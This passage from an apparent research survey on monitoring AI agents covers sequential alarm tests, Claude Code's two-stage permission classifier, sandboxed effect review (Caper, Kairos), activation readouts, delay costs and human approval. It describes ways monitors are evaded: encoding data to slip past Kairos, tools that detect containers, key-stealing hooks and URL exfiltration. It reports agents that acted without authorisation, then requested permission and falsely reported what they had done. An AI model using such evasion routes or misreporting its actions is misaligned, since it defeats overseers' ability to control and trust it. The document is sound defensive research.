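Suppose 30% of runs fail, so the prior odds of failure are 3 to 7. If the classifier puts the chance of failure at 75% after the third step, the odds are now 3 to 1. Dividing these by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio of 7. This ratio can account for dependence between the scores because the classifier uses them all together.

There are two ways to set the boundary. The first uses the guarantee for e-processes, so a 5% limit on false alarms means a boundary of 20. The second records the highest ratio that each successful calibration run reached, and sets the boundary so that, with high confidence, at most 5% of successful runs would cross it. Sadhuka and colleagues generally recommend the second, which applies a single calibrated threshold to a learned likelihood ratio instead of the raw score.

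A verifier whose scores are accurate probabilities still needs this step. In an example from the same paper, a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. About half of all successful runs come from the low-scoring group, so an alarm for every run scored below 1% has a false-alarm rate of about 50%, rather than the 1% one might expect from the threshold.

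### What E-valuator caught

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three AI agents and, as a sixth dataset, on chess games between people:

| Dataset | Task | Agent | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | School mathematics | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several sources | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| MedQA | Medical questions | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
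| MATH | Harder mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | Model trained to score reasoning steps |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many subjects | Claude Sonnet 4 | Model trained to score reasoning steps |
| LiChess | Chess | Human players | Stockfish, a chess program |

The version with the calibrated boundary caught the most failed runs among the methods that kept false alarms within the limit. On HotpotQA, with the limit at 50%, the results were:

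| Method | False alarms | Failed runs caught | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on recalibrated scores | 61% | 84% | 1.4 |
| E-valuator, calibrated boundary | 48% | 81% | 1.7 |
| E-valuator, e-process boundary | 21% | 62% | 3.0 |

The first method caught slightly more failures, but only by exceeding the limit. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, the running example's losses of 100 and 1 would justify blocking an action only at a ratio of at least 10, and none of these alarms reaches that. A limit of 50% is far looser than most action monitors could use.

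The e-process boundary is conservative on short runs because its guarantee covers runs of any length. MedQA runs averaged 2.4 steps, and with the same 50% limit only 4.5% of successful runs triggered an alarm. In chess, where games often last more than 50 moves, the two boundaries performed about equally. But when the limit was set low in chess, the e-process boundary's false-alarm rate exceeded it, because errors in the estimated ratios were larger in long games.

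Stopping a run at the first alarm also saved computation. On MATH, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 81% of the tokens. Using thresholds on the verifier's scores took more than 95% of the tokens to keep the same accuracy. Many of the MATH alarms came right after the first step, when a sequential test is still a single look.

### A single threshold against E-valuator

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, from July 2026, compared E-valuator with the simpler rule of raising an alarm as soon as one score crosses a fixed threshold. The researchers set that threshold using conformal risk control or its high-confidence version. All the monitors used the same scores and calibration data.

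| Data | Which caught more | Which raised alarms earlier |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mistral 7B | About equal when both used high-confidence calibration | Threshold, about halfway through the solution |
| FineHarm, single harmful or harmless replies | Threshold, with nearly all harmful replies caught | Threshold |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to elicit harmful replies | E-valuator with the calibrated boundary, though it caught less than 80% | Threshold |

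On MATH, E-valuator with the e-process boundary caught the most wrong solutions at strict false-alarm limits. With Mistral, however, its false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% and 10% limits, so some of that advantage came from the extra false alarms.

The similar detection rates are less surprising because E-valuator's calibrated version also uses a threshold. Learning the likelihood ratios helps if the pattern of scores over time carries information that the lowest score does not, but it requires enough labelled runs of each length.

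The difference in speed is harder to interpret. The researchers measured delay as the share of a sequence the model had produced when the alarm went off, averaged over the bad sequences that each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches some difficult cases near the end will have a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. Comparing the monitors only on sequences both caught would show how much of the gap comes from a difference in speed.

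The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. For Mistral's solutions, the researchers replaced the verifier with a signal that needs no extra model, the probability Mistral assigned to its least likely token in each step. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50% for all the monitors. There is a similar contrast between the FineHarm dataset, whose verifier was trained to detect harm token by token, and the red-teaming test, which used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

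The threshold can also limit misses instead of false alarms, which is an advantage for an operator who cares most about misses. E-valuator guarantees only the false-alarm rate.

### From wrong answers to irreversible actions

Both studies label a whole sequence as good or bad. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem usually does no harm until somebody relies on the answer, so an alarm on the last step protects people as well as one on the first, apart from the wasted computation. But if an agent deletes a database on step 3 of 10, an alarm on step 5 is too late.

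A detection rate can therefore mislead when a monitor watches actions. Suppose one monitor catches 70% of harmful sessions and raises 80% of those alarms before the damage, while another catches 80% but raises only half of its alarms in time. The first prevents harm in 56% of harmful sessions and the second in only 40%. Neither study measured how many alarms came before the damage. The red-teaming conversations come closest to this situation, because a harmful reply may reach the user several turns before the conversation ends.

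Failures were also common in the mathematics tests, where Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% of the problems wrong and Mistral got 74% wrong. An action monitor may have to find one harmful action in a thousand, so it would need a much lower false-alarm rate than most of those in the experiments.

The calibration methods should transfer to actions if the operator has suitable labelled runs and counts an alarm as a success only when it comes before the irreversible step. The finding that better scores help more than a better rule probably transfers too. The ranking of the two rules may not transfer, because the threshold's earlier alarms are an advantage when harm is sudden, but an agent that leaks records over many steps leaves time for a test that accumulates evidence.

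### Good ranking with few detections

As Gao's October 2026 test on planted instructions showed, a monitor can rank attempts well and still catch none of the harmful ones at a 5% limit. Gao also tested monitors that recognise high-stakes messages or predict whether a model will refuse a request. These monitors used either the text alone or the text together with the model's internal activations:

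| Task and evidence | Chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one | Caught at a 5% limit | Caught at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages, text | 94% | 38% | 67% |
| High-stakes messages, text and activations | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals, text and other models' forecasts | 90% | 61% | 74% |
| Refusals, the same and activations | 93% | 72% | 78% |

The ranking figures in the first two rows differ by only two percentage points, but the second monitor catches many more cases at the 5% limit.

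Improving detection at a strict false-alarm limit can lower the ranking figure. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to focus on false-alarm rates below 10%, its ranking figure fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. These were exploratory analyses on test data whose results Gao had already seen.

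In a fourth test, on an agent that uses a web browser, Gao could not set a usable threshold. At 95% confidence, the method needs at least 29 independent harmless task types for a 10% limit and 59 for a 5% limit, but Gao had only 23 for calibration. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm and detection rates were both zero.

### Claude Code's two stages

A monitor that ranks actions well but can't meet a strict false-alarm limit may still be useful as a first filter. It can use a low threshold for flagging actions, and a slower check can then remove most of the false alarms. Anthropic uses this design in auto mode, which it released for Claude Code in March 2026.

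Fixed rules first let through actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at release. In the first stage, the classifier is told to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, a second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding. The action stays on hold until the classifier finishes. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

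| | Harmless actions blocked, real traffic | Harmful actions missed, real overreach | Harmful actions missed, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. It reviews only actions that the first stage would have blocked, so it can only confirm the block or approve the action. Approving a harmless action removes a false alarm, while approving a harmful one adds a miss. The second stage can't catch harmful actions that the first stage allowed, because it never receives them.

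To catch harmful actions that the first stage misses, the monitor would have to take a second look at actions it has not flagged, which could only remove misses and add false alarms. This is usually a poor use of a slow check. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the first stage leaves 66 harmful actions among about 914,000 unflagged ones in every million. With a loss of 100 per miss, even a perfect second look would reduce the average loss by only 0.007 per unflagged action. Anthropic's imperfect second stage reduces it by about 0.82 per flagged action, before counting the delay and computation it adds.

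### When the second look pays

Let *h* be the share of harmful actions among those that reach the classifier. The second stage lowers the false-alarm rate by 8.1 percentage points and raises the miss rate by 10.4. With a loss of 1 per false alarm and 100 per miss, the average change per action is:

loss avoided = 0.081 × (1 − *h*)

loss added = 0.104 × *h* × 100

The second stage is worthwhile only if *h* / (1 − *h*) is below 0.081 / 10.4, or about 1 to 128, which means that fewer than about 0.8% of actions are harmful. The next table gives the total loss over a million actions, excluding the cost of running the classifier.

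| Share harmful | Allow everything | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 85,652 | 5,700 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 91,515 | 20,996 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 150,150 | 173,960 |

At 0.1%, the first stage alone is barely better than no monitor, because its flags have a likelihood ratio of only 11. The second stage makes the monitor worthwhile at 0.1% but does more harm than good at 1%.

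This is consistent with the theorem that free evidence doesn't hurt on average, because the theorem assumes that the monitor can choose how to respond to the result, while auto mode always follows the second stage. An action that the first stage flags and the second clears has a likelihood ratio of 0.104 / 0.081, or about 1.3, so it is slightly more likely to be harmful than an unexamined action. If more than 0.8% of actions are harmful, the odds that such an action is harmful exceed 1 to 100, and the monitor should block it even though the second stage cleared it.

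The break-even point also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, a second look is worthwhile only when fewer than about 0.08% of actions are harmful, so at a base rate of 0.1% the monitor should block on the first flag. An operator could therefore let the second look overrule flags on actions whose damage is easy to repair, but not on destructive ones.

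These break-even figures are rough because the error rates come from different datasets. The false alarms come from ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The 52 harmful cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed. The rise in misses is only about five of those cases. If it were three, the break-even share would be about 1.4%, and if it were eight, about 0.5%. With the error rates for synthetic data theft, the break-even share would be about 2%.

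### Whether two looks by one model are independent

A classifier that checks the same action repeatedly tends to make the same mistakes each time. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two prompts to the same model may likewise amount to a single detector with extra delay.

Auto mode uses the same model and nearly the same prompt for both stages, but the second stage adds a good deal of evidence. It confirms about 89% of correct flags and only 4.7% of false ones, a ratio of about 19. Multiplied by the first stage's ratio of 11, that gives an overall ratio of roughly 200. The first stage has to answer immediately and lean towards blocking, so a little reasoning can correct many of its false alarms.

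But reasoning can't supply facts that are missing from the transcript. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the target, scale or risk of an action unclear. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It was therefore slightly less likely to block a harmful action than a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of about 0.93), so on this workload its blocks were no better than random blocking.

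Across all 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81% of the harmful ones. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's. But the rates do show how much a monitor's likelihood ratio can vary with the task.

Anthropic's August 2026 results suggest that extra information helps. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from a study with 1,053 testers. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic cases, and then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier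 version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic did not publish new false-alarm rates or separate results for each stage, so these figures don't update the break-even calculation.

### A second look that runs the command

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that new information matters more than rereading. The paper's system, Caper, runs each proposed shell command in an isolated container and records what it does. A language model then gets a short report of the effects and decides whether the user's request covers them. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes. If not, the system restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason. Unlike an ordinary hold, this lets the monitor examine an action's consequences before they become permanent.

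Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They gave the same model different evidence:

| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
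| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More dialogue made the model more cautious about both dangerous and safe tasks without helping it tell them apart. Predicting the effects reduced harm further but left the false alarms unchanged. Nearly all the false alarms disappeared only when the model observed the effects. With the 100-to-1 losses, observing effects works better than predicting them unless more than about 13% of tasks are dangerous.

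The twins exaggerate this advantage, because Wu and colleagues designed them so that the request and command contain no clue. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, the difference was smaller. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code. Both monitors used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode result doesn't measure Anthropic's classifier.

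The extra evidence didn't slow the median approval, which took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds for the same model without it. But the report covers a single run, and a malicious tool could detect the container or delay its harm. The container also has no network access, so if an agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, Caper could report the attempted connection but not which branches would be deleted or whether anyone had another copy.

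## What waiting costs and whether harm can be undone

A typical approval with Caper took 3.2 seconds. That hardly matters for one command, but 200 such approvals would add more than ten minutes to a task. Idle time is also only one part of delay cost, which includes:

- the time the agent stands idle while a check runs
- interruptions to people who have to answer questions
- actions that no longer fit the situation by the time someone approves them
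- protection lost when frustrated users switch the monitor off
- harm that happens while an action runs under watch

A faster check reduces the idle time, but it doesn't help a user who has to answer ten needless questions.

### How long checks take

In a test of 277 steps from 50 cases, *SAFETY SENTRY*, the guard model that decides whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse, took 1.57 seconds per step on a single NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. The agent it was checking, GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step, so the guard made each step 42% longer. Llama Guard took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, but it only labels actions "safe" or "unsafe", while *SAFETY SENTRY* also writes a reason and, if needed, a question for the user. *SAFETY SENTRY* outputs its decision before the reason, so an operator could release approved actions slightly before the full 1.57 seconds have passed.

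The gap can be much wider. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) compares a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning with a readout of the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing text. The readout is a weighted sum of these numbers, taken just before the agent writes a tool call. The researchers trained it to distinguish unauthorised actions from other actions, including the same action in a matched task where it was authorised.

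The reasoning monitor, a 27-billion-parameter model, took about 33 seconds per call on an H100 processor, and one call in ten took more than 55 seconds. The agents took between 5.8 and 30 seconds per turn. The readout took 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary CPU when it could reuse activations from the agent's own run. When the agent's model had to process the text again to produce them, scoring took 32 to 97 milliseconds.

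The readout was nearly as accurate as the reasoning monitor, despite its speed. Both ranked a violation above an acceptable action about 94% of the time, though the reasoning monitor did slightly better on the cases both had judged. Depending on the agent, the readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of authorised versions of the same actions, which implies a likelihood ratio between 6 and 14. Using the readout requires access to the agent's activations, which most customers of closed models don't have.

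Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, measured whole tasks instead of single checks. Their verifier reads an airline service agent's conversation with a customer and checks whether a proposed booking, cancellation or other change follows company policy. It skips tool calls that only look something up, so it ran 1.1 to 1.6 times per task. The times below come from 200 simulated tasks per row, using the vendors' hosted models.

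| Agent | Verifier | Median check | Average task without checks | Average task with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4 | 7.9 s | 32.4 s | 45.3 s |
| GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4-mini | 2.6 s | 32.4 s | 32.8 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 s | 38.7 s | 57.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.2 s | 67.5 s | 112.3 s |

When the agent and verifier are the same model, the checks account for about two thirds to three quarters of the added time, estimated by multiplying the median check time by the number of checks. Most of the rest probably comes from the extra conversation after a block. In tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 and its customer needed 3.8 turns more than the usual 19.3. The small verifier added 0.4 seconds, which is less than a single check takes, so differences of a few seconds between rows may be noise.

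Waiting for a verifier also improved results. The share of tasks that GPT 5.4 got right in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% with the full-size verifier and to 52% with the small one.

### The delay over 200 actions

An agent that takes 3.75 seconds per action needs 12.5 minutes for 200 actions. The next table shows how much time each kind of check would add if the agent always waited for the result.

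| Check | Time per check | All 200 actions | 5% of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout, activations available | 9–19 µs | Under 4 ms | Under 0.2 ms |
| Readout, running the model again | 32–97 ms | 6–19 s | 0.3–1 s |
| Llama Guard | 0.15 s | 30 s | 1.5 s |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | 5.2 min | 16 s |
| Policy verifier, GPT 5.4-mini | 2.6 s | 8.7 min | 26 s |
| Policy verifier, GPT 5.4 | 7.9 s | 26 min | 79 s |
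| Reasoning monitor | 33 s | 110 min | 5.5 min |

The hardware, models and tasks differ, so the table gives only rough magnitudes. A person who takes six minutes to answer would add 20 hours if asked about every action, and one hour if asked about 5% of them.

The operator still needs a way to pick the 5%. Kang and colleagues pick by type of action. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest running the readout on every action and sending only flagged ones to a slower check. Running a 97-millisecond readout on every action and the reasoning monitor on ten flagged ones would take about six minutes in total, instead of 110. But the share of actions flagged can vary widely. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain planted instructions, a recalibrated readout flagged 2.8% of one model's actions and 16% of another's. At 16%, the two checks would add about 18 minutes.

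Average times also don't show how long the slowest calls take. If one call in ten takes more than 55 seconds, a task with ten calls has a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Processing many calls together uses less processor time per call but doesn't shorten the wait. When Fayyazi and colleagues ran 24 calls at once, each used 3.2 seconds of processor time, which comes to about 76 seconds for the whole batch. Batching is therefore better suited to a monitor that only observes actions than to one that holds them until it reaches a decision.

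### Interruptions, switched-off monitors and stale approvals

On its main test set, *SAFETY SENTRY* asked the user about 5% of the actions it should have executed without asking, or ten needless questions per 200 harmless actions. On an email service left out of its training, the rate was 16%, or 33 questions per 200.

The guard, a 4-billion-parameter model, chose correctly among its three answers 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model. Some of this lead comes from learning the labelling rules, since the same process produced the training and test labels. On the email service the lead was smaller, with scores of 85% and 81%.

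The guard lets an action run without asking the user only if the probability of "execute" (relative to "ask") reaches a threshold. An operator can raise this threshold to reduce risk, but the guard will then ask more questions. The threshold that best balanced unnecessary questions against actions that should have been questioned was 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The guard can also use notes about a user's preferences, such as advance approval for routine edits. In a test where these notes changed the right answer, the guard was correct 87% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.7.

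Fayyazi and colleagues reduced interruptions by asking only after a repeated warning. At the first flag in a task, their system adjusts the agent's activations and has it rewrite the step. At later flags, it asks an approver before the action runs. In tasks where the action was authorised, the system asked between 0.015 and 0.51 questions per task, depending on the agent. When another model answered the questions and could refer unclear ones to a person, it referred about a quarter, though the researchers tested this on logged questions and not in live tasks. Violations fell from 70% to 9% of unauthorised tasks for one agent, but only from 78% to 60% for another.

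Needless questions can also lead users to turn off the monitor, as Trębacz and colleagues warned. In the earlier comparison, Anthropic's two-stage monitor avoided a loss of about 0.08 per action when 1 action in 1,000 was harmful. Suppose each needless question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a user turn the monitor off for the next 10,000 actions. The expected loss is about 0.8 per question, nearly as much as wrongly blocking a harmless action. Both figures for the user's behaviour are invented, but even a small chance of losing the monitor can matter more than the few seconds the question takes.

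An approval can also go out of date. If an agent asks in the evening to delete an old branch and the user agrees the next morning, a colleague may have added work to it overnight. If the chance of new work is 1% each hour, there is an 11% chance that a 12-hour wait ends with the user approving the deletion of work they never saw. To prevent this, the system can record the branch's latest commit when it asks, and delete the branch only if that commit is still the latest.

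### When to let the action run during the check

When a check is worthwhile, whether to hold the action or let it run until the check finishes depends mainly on how much of the harm the monitor could undo.

Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, and *h* the loss from holding it until the verdict. Let *u* be the loss that would remain if the action ran, proved harmful and the monitor then undid what it could, including the work of undoing it. If the check misses the harm, the loss is the same either way. If the check catches it, holding prevents the whole loss, while running first leaves *u*. Running first therefore adds an expected loss of at most *p* × *u*, and the monitor should let the action run during the check if

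*p* × *u* < *h*.

This leaves out the work of undoing harmless actions that the check flags by mistake.

Suppose the risk is 1%, each minute of holding adds a loss of 0.02, and the check takes 33 seconds. A bad edit to a file under version control would cause a loss of 100 if it stayed, but restoring the old version takes little effort, so *u* is 0.5. If the sender of an outgoing payment would recover only a tenth of the money, *u* is 90.

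| | Edit under version control | Outgoing payment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that remains after undoing | 0.5 | 90 |
| Expected loss from running first | 0.005 | 0.9 |
| Loss from holding | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Better choice | Run first | Hold |

Holding the edit during a 1.57-second check adds a loss of only 0.0005, so the monitor should hold it too. Running the edit before the check finishes makes sense only when the check is so slow that the loss from waiting outweighs the harm at stake.

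The payment can wait much longer than 33 seconds. At a 1% risk, the 90%-accurate check from the earlier examples was worth 0.79, so the hold could last about 40 minutes before blocking outright became the better choice. A shorter deadline or a legal limit on payment delays would reduce that time.

If harm builds up steadily, the length of the check hardly affects whether the monitor should hold the agent during it. An agent that would leak records worth 100 over 200 minutes does 0.5 of harm per minute, while holding it loses 0.02 per minute. Both losses grow in proportion to the length of the check, so the monitor should let the agent continue if the probability of a leak is below 4%.

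### When undoing fails

Harm can often be only partly undone, which is a serious objection to this rule. Suppose, in the edit example, that restoring the file fails 5% of the time and leaves the full loss of 100. The remaining loss then averages about 5.5 instead of 0.5, so the monitor should hold the edit. Running the edit first is better only if restoring fails less than about 0.6% of the time. An operator who relies on backups therefore needs to test that they work.

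Version control restores only what someone has committed to it, and it can't reverse what a file has already caused. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web guide that tells an agent to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Installing one is an ordinary part of setting up a project, and the file is easy to delete. But if the hook sends the user's private key to an attacker at the next commit, the attacker still has the key after the file is deleted.

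The owner of a stolen key can make the copy useless by replacing the key, but nobody can replace a customer's medical history. The objection is therefore strongest for confidential data, where almost all of the loss may remain after any attempt to undo it. It also applies to some actions that look harmless. For example, a request to fetch a web page can carry stolen data in the address, and a monitor that allows every "read" without checking it would miss this.

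### Holding the effects while the agent continues

Kairos, a system that Hempel and colleagues released in October 2026, partly addresses this problem. It lets the agent keep working but stops uncertain effects from reaching the outside world, so the monitor can see what the agent does next before releasing them.

The agent runs in a small virtual machine whose file changes and network traffic all pass through the monitor. An operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive it. Kairos refuses effects that the policy forbids and releases those whose destination and other key values come from a trusted source, as long as the recipient may have the data. It treats the rest in one of three ways:

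| Effect | What Kairos does | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a project file | Applies the change to a separate copy | The changed copy |
| A request that changes something elsewhere | Holds it at the network boundary | A placeholder reply |
| A request that fetches content | Decides before sending it | Nothing until the decision |

In the hook example, Kairos writes the hook to the copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the hook tries to send the key and the policy blocks the attempt. A language model or a person then reviews the record and discards the hook. If the reviewer had found nothing wrong, Kairos would have copied the hook into the real project.

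Kairos's basic machinery adds little delay, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per network request. Calls to the reviewing model increased token use by 17.7% in normal runs and 33.6% under attack. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, about the same as without the monitor. A strict version that refused every uncertain effect completed only 42.7%, and attacks succeeded about as often as with standard Kairos.

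This comparison doesn't show how much waiting contributed. The strict version lacked both the deferral and the reviewer, so immediate review might have recovered many of the same tasks. Hempel and colleagues point out that no existing benchmark includes attacks made up of individually legitimate steps, the kind of attack where later evidence should help most. They ran the benchmarks with simulated tools and measured the delays separately on the real system.

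Repeated deferral was a clear weakness of Kairos. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks to 1.7%, but under attack the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. If each hold independently kept 90%, a 200-action task with ten holds would keep only 35% of its usual success rate.

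In Kairos, an approval covers a single effect, so the next action that uses the same untrusted address needs another one. The agent may build later steps on a placeholder for a held effect. If Kairos then refuses the effect, it can't erase the placeholder from the agent's memory. The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time. If another effect needs holding, the reviewer has to decide on the earlier group first, perhaps before any useful evidence has appeared.

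Kairos does not fully prevent data leaks, either. It recognises sensitive data by matching text, so an agent could avoid detection by encoding a file before sending it. If the destination is trusted, the policy would then release the data without review.

### What review after the fact can do

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring as a series of layers: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The monitoring is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates.

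How much harm a delayed response prevents depends on the lag. SecurityWeek reported that one developer allows up to 30 minutes to resolve a high-priority alert. An agent that acts every 3.75 seconds can take 480 actions in that time. The agent leaking records over 200 minutes would have done 15% of its damage by then, so stopping it would still prevent most of the loss. The same response would come too late to stop a payment or the deletion of a database. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly lists sandboxes and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring.

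Reviewers also need a record that the agent did not write. Fayyazi and colleagues examined 1,081 cases in which an agent took an action it had learned was not authorised. In some of these cases, the agent then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted. Its final report was false in 70% of those cases, compared with 8% of the others. A reviewer who saw only the request and the refusal would conclude that the action had not been taken. The log of executed actions would show what the agent had done and therefore what there was to undo.

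## Whether the reviewer knows more than the monitor

Deferring to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer's answer depends on whether the action is harmful. If reviewers approve harmful actions about as often as harmless ones, an approval is almost no evidence that the action is harmless, and waiting for it only causes delay.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic published a test of this for Claude Code in August 2026. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment and answer permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

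The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Asking them about everything it allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier blocked the other 937 dangerous commands, and giving the testers the final say on everything it blocked would have let 800 of those 937 through.

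The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider it a core weakness of approval prompts. Another possible explanation is that the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

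Anthropic sells the classifier that did better in the study, and the testers were not protecting their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study measured. The study tested only whether people notice danger. A user's main advantage over a classifier is knowing what they meant, but the testers had no tasks of their own, such as cleaning up their old branches. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

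Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 1 in 1,000 commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they are willing to push back on some questions, though they may reject a plan just because they prefer another design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that some clicked through familiar prompts or skipped review under time pressure. A system that learns from past approvals what to allow without asking may therefore learn users' habits instead of their preferences.

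### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

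These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. Users also choose their mode, and those doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but can't establish that manual approval caused the extra harm.

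### What an approval is worth as evidence

The testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and users approve 97% of all prompts, most of them presumably for ordinary commands. An approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. The figure is rough because it combines data from two groups of people.

If an action has a 1% risk of harm, an approval lowers the odds of harm from 1:99 to about 1:111. That is slightly below the 1:100 threshold for blocking, so the approval is just enough to allow the action. At a 1.2% risk, the monitor should block the action even if the user approved it.

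A refusal is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 13.6 / 3, or about 4.5. It can justify blocking an action the monitor would otherwise allow if the risk is at least 0.22%. Asking the user can therefore change the decision only when the risk is between about 0.22% and 1.1%, and within that range it lowers the expected loss by at most about 0.1. The 90% accurate check in the earlier examples lowered the expected loss by 0.79 at a 1% risk. If each minute on hold adds a loss of 0.02, a wait of just over five minutes cancels the benefit of asking.

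Late in a session, the reviewer's answer is even less informative. If reviewers refuse 5% of dangerous commands and still refuse 3% of ordinary ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.98, and a refusal multiplies them by only 1.7.

One objection is that approval is also consent. If the user owns the branches, approving the deletion authorises it, however likely it was to be unauthorised before. This is a good reason to ask about the user's own property. The user's approval gives less protection to a colleague whose work is on the same server, especially if the user didn't read the prompt.

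### Learning which cases to hand over

A monitor can try to learn which actions people judge better than it does, instead of sending them every uncertain one. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel called this learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They trained a classifier together with a rule for handing cases over, taking the outside decision-maker's behaviour into account. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, write the basic training loss for each case as

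loss = *g* × [monitor is wrong] + (1 − *g*) × [reviewer is wrong]

Here *g* is the probability that the monitor decides the case itself, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Training lowers the average loss by raising *g* where the monitor makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer and lowering *g* where it makes more.

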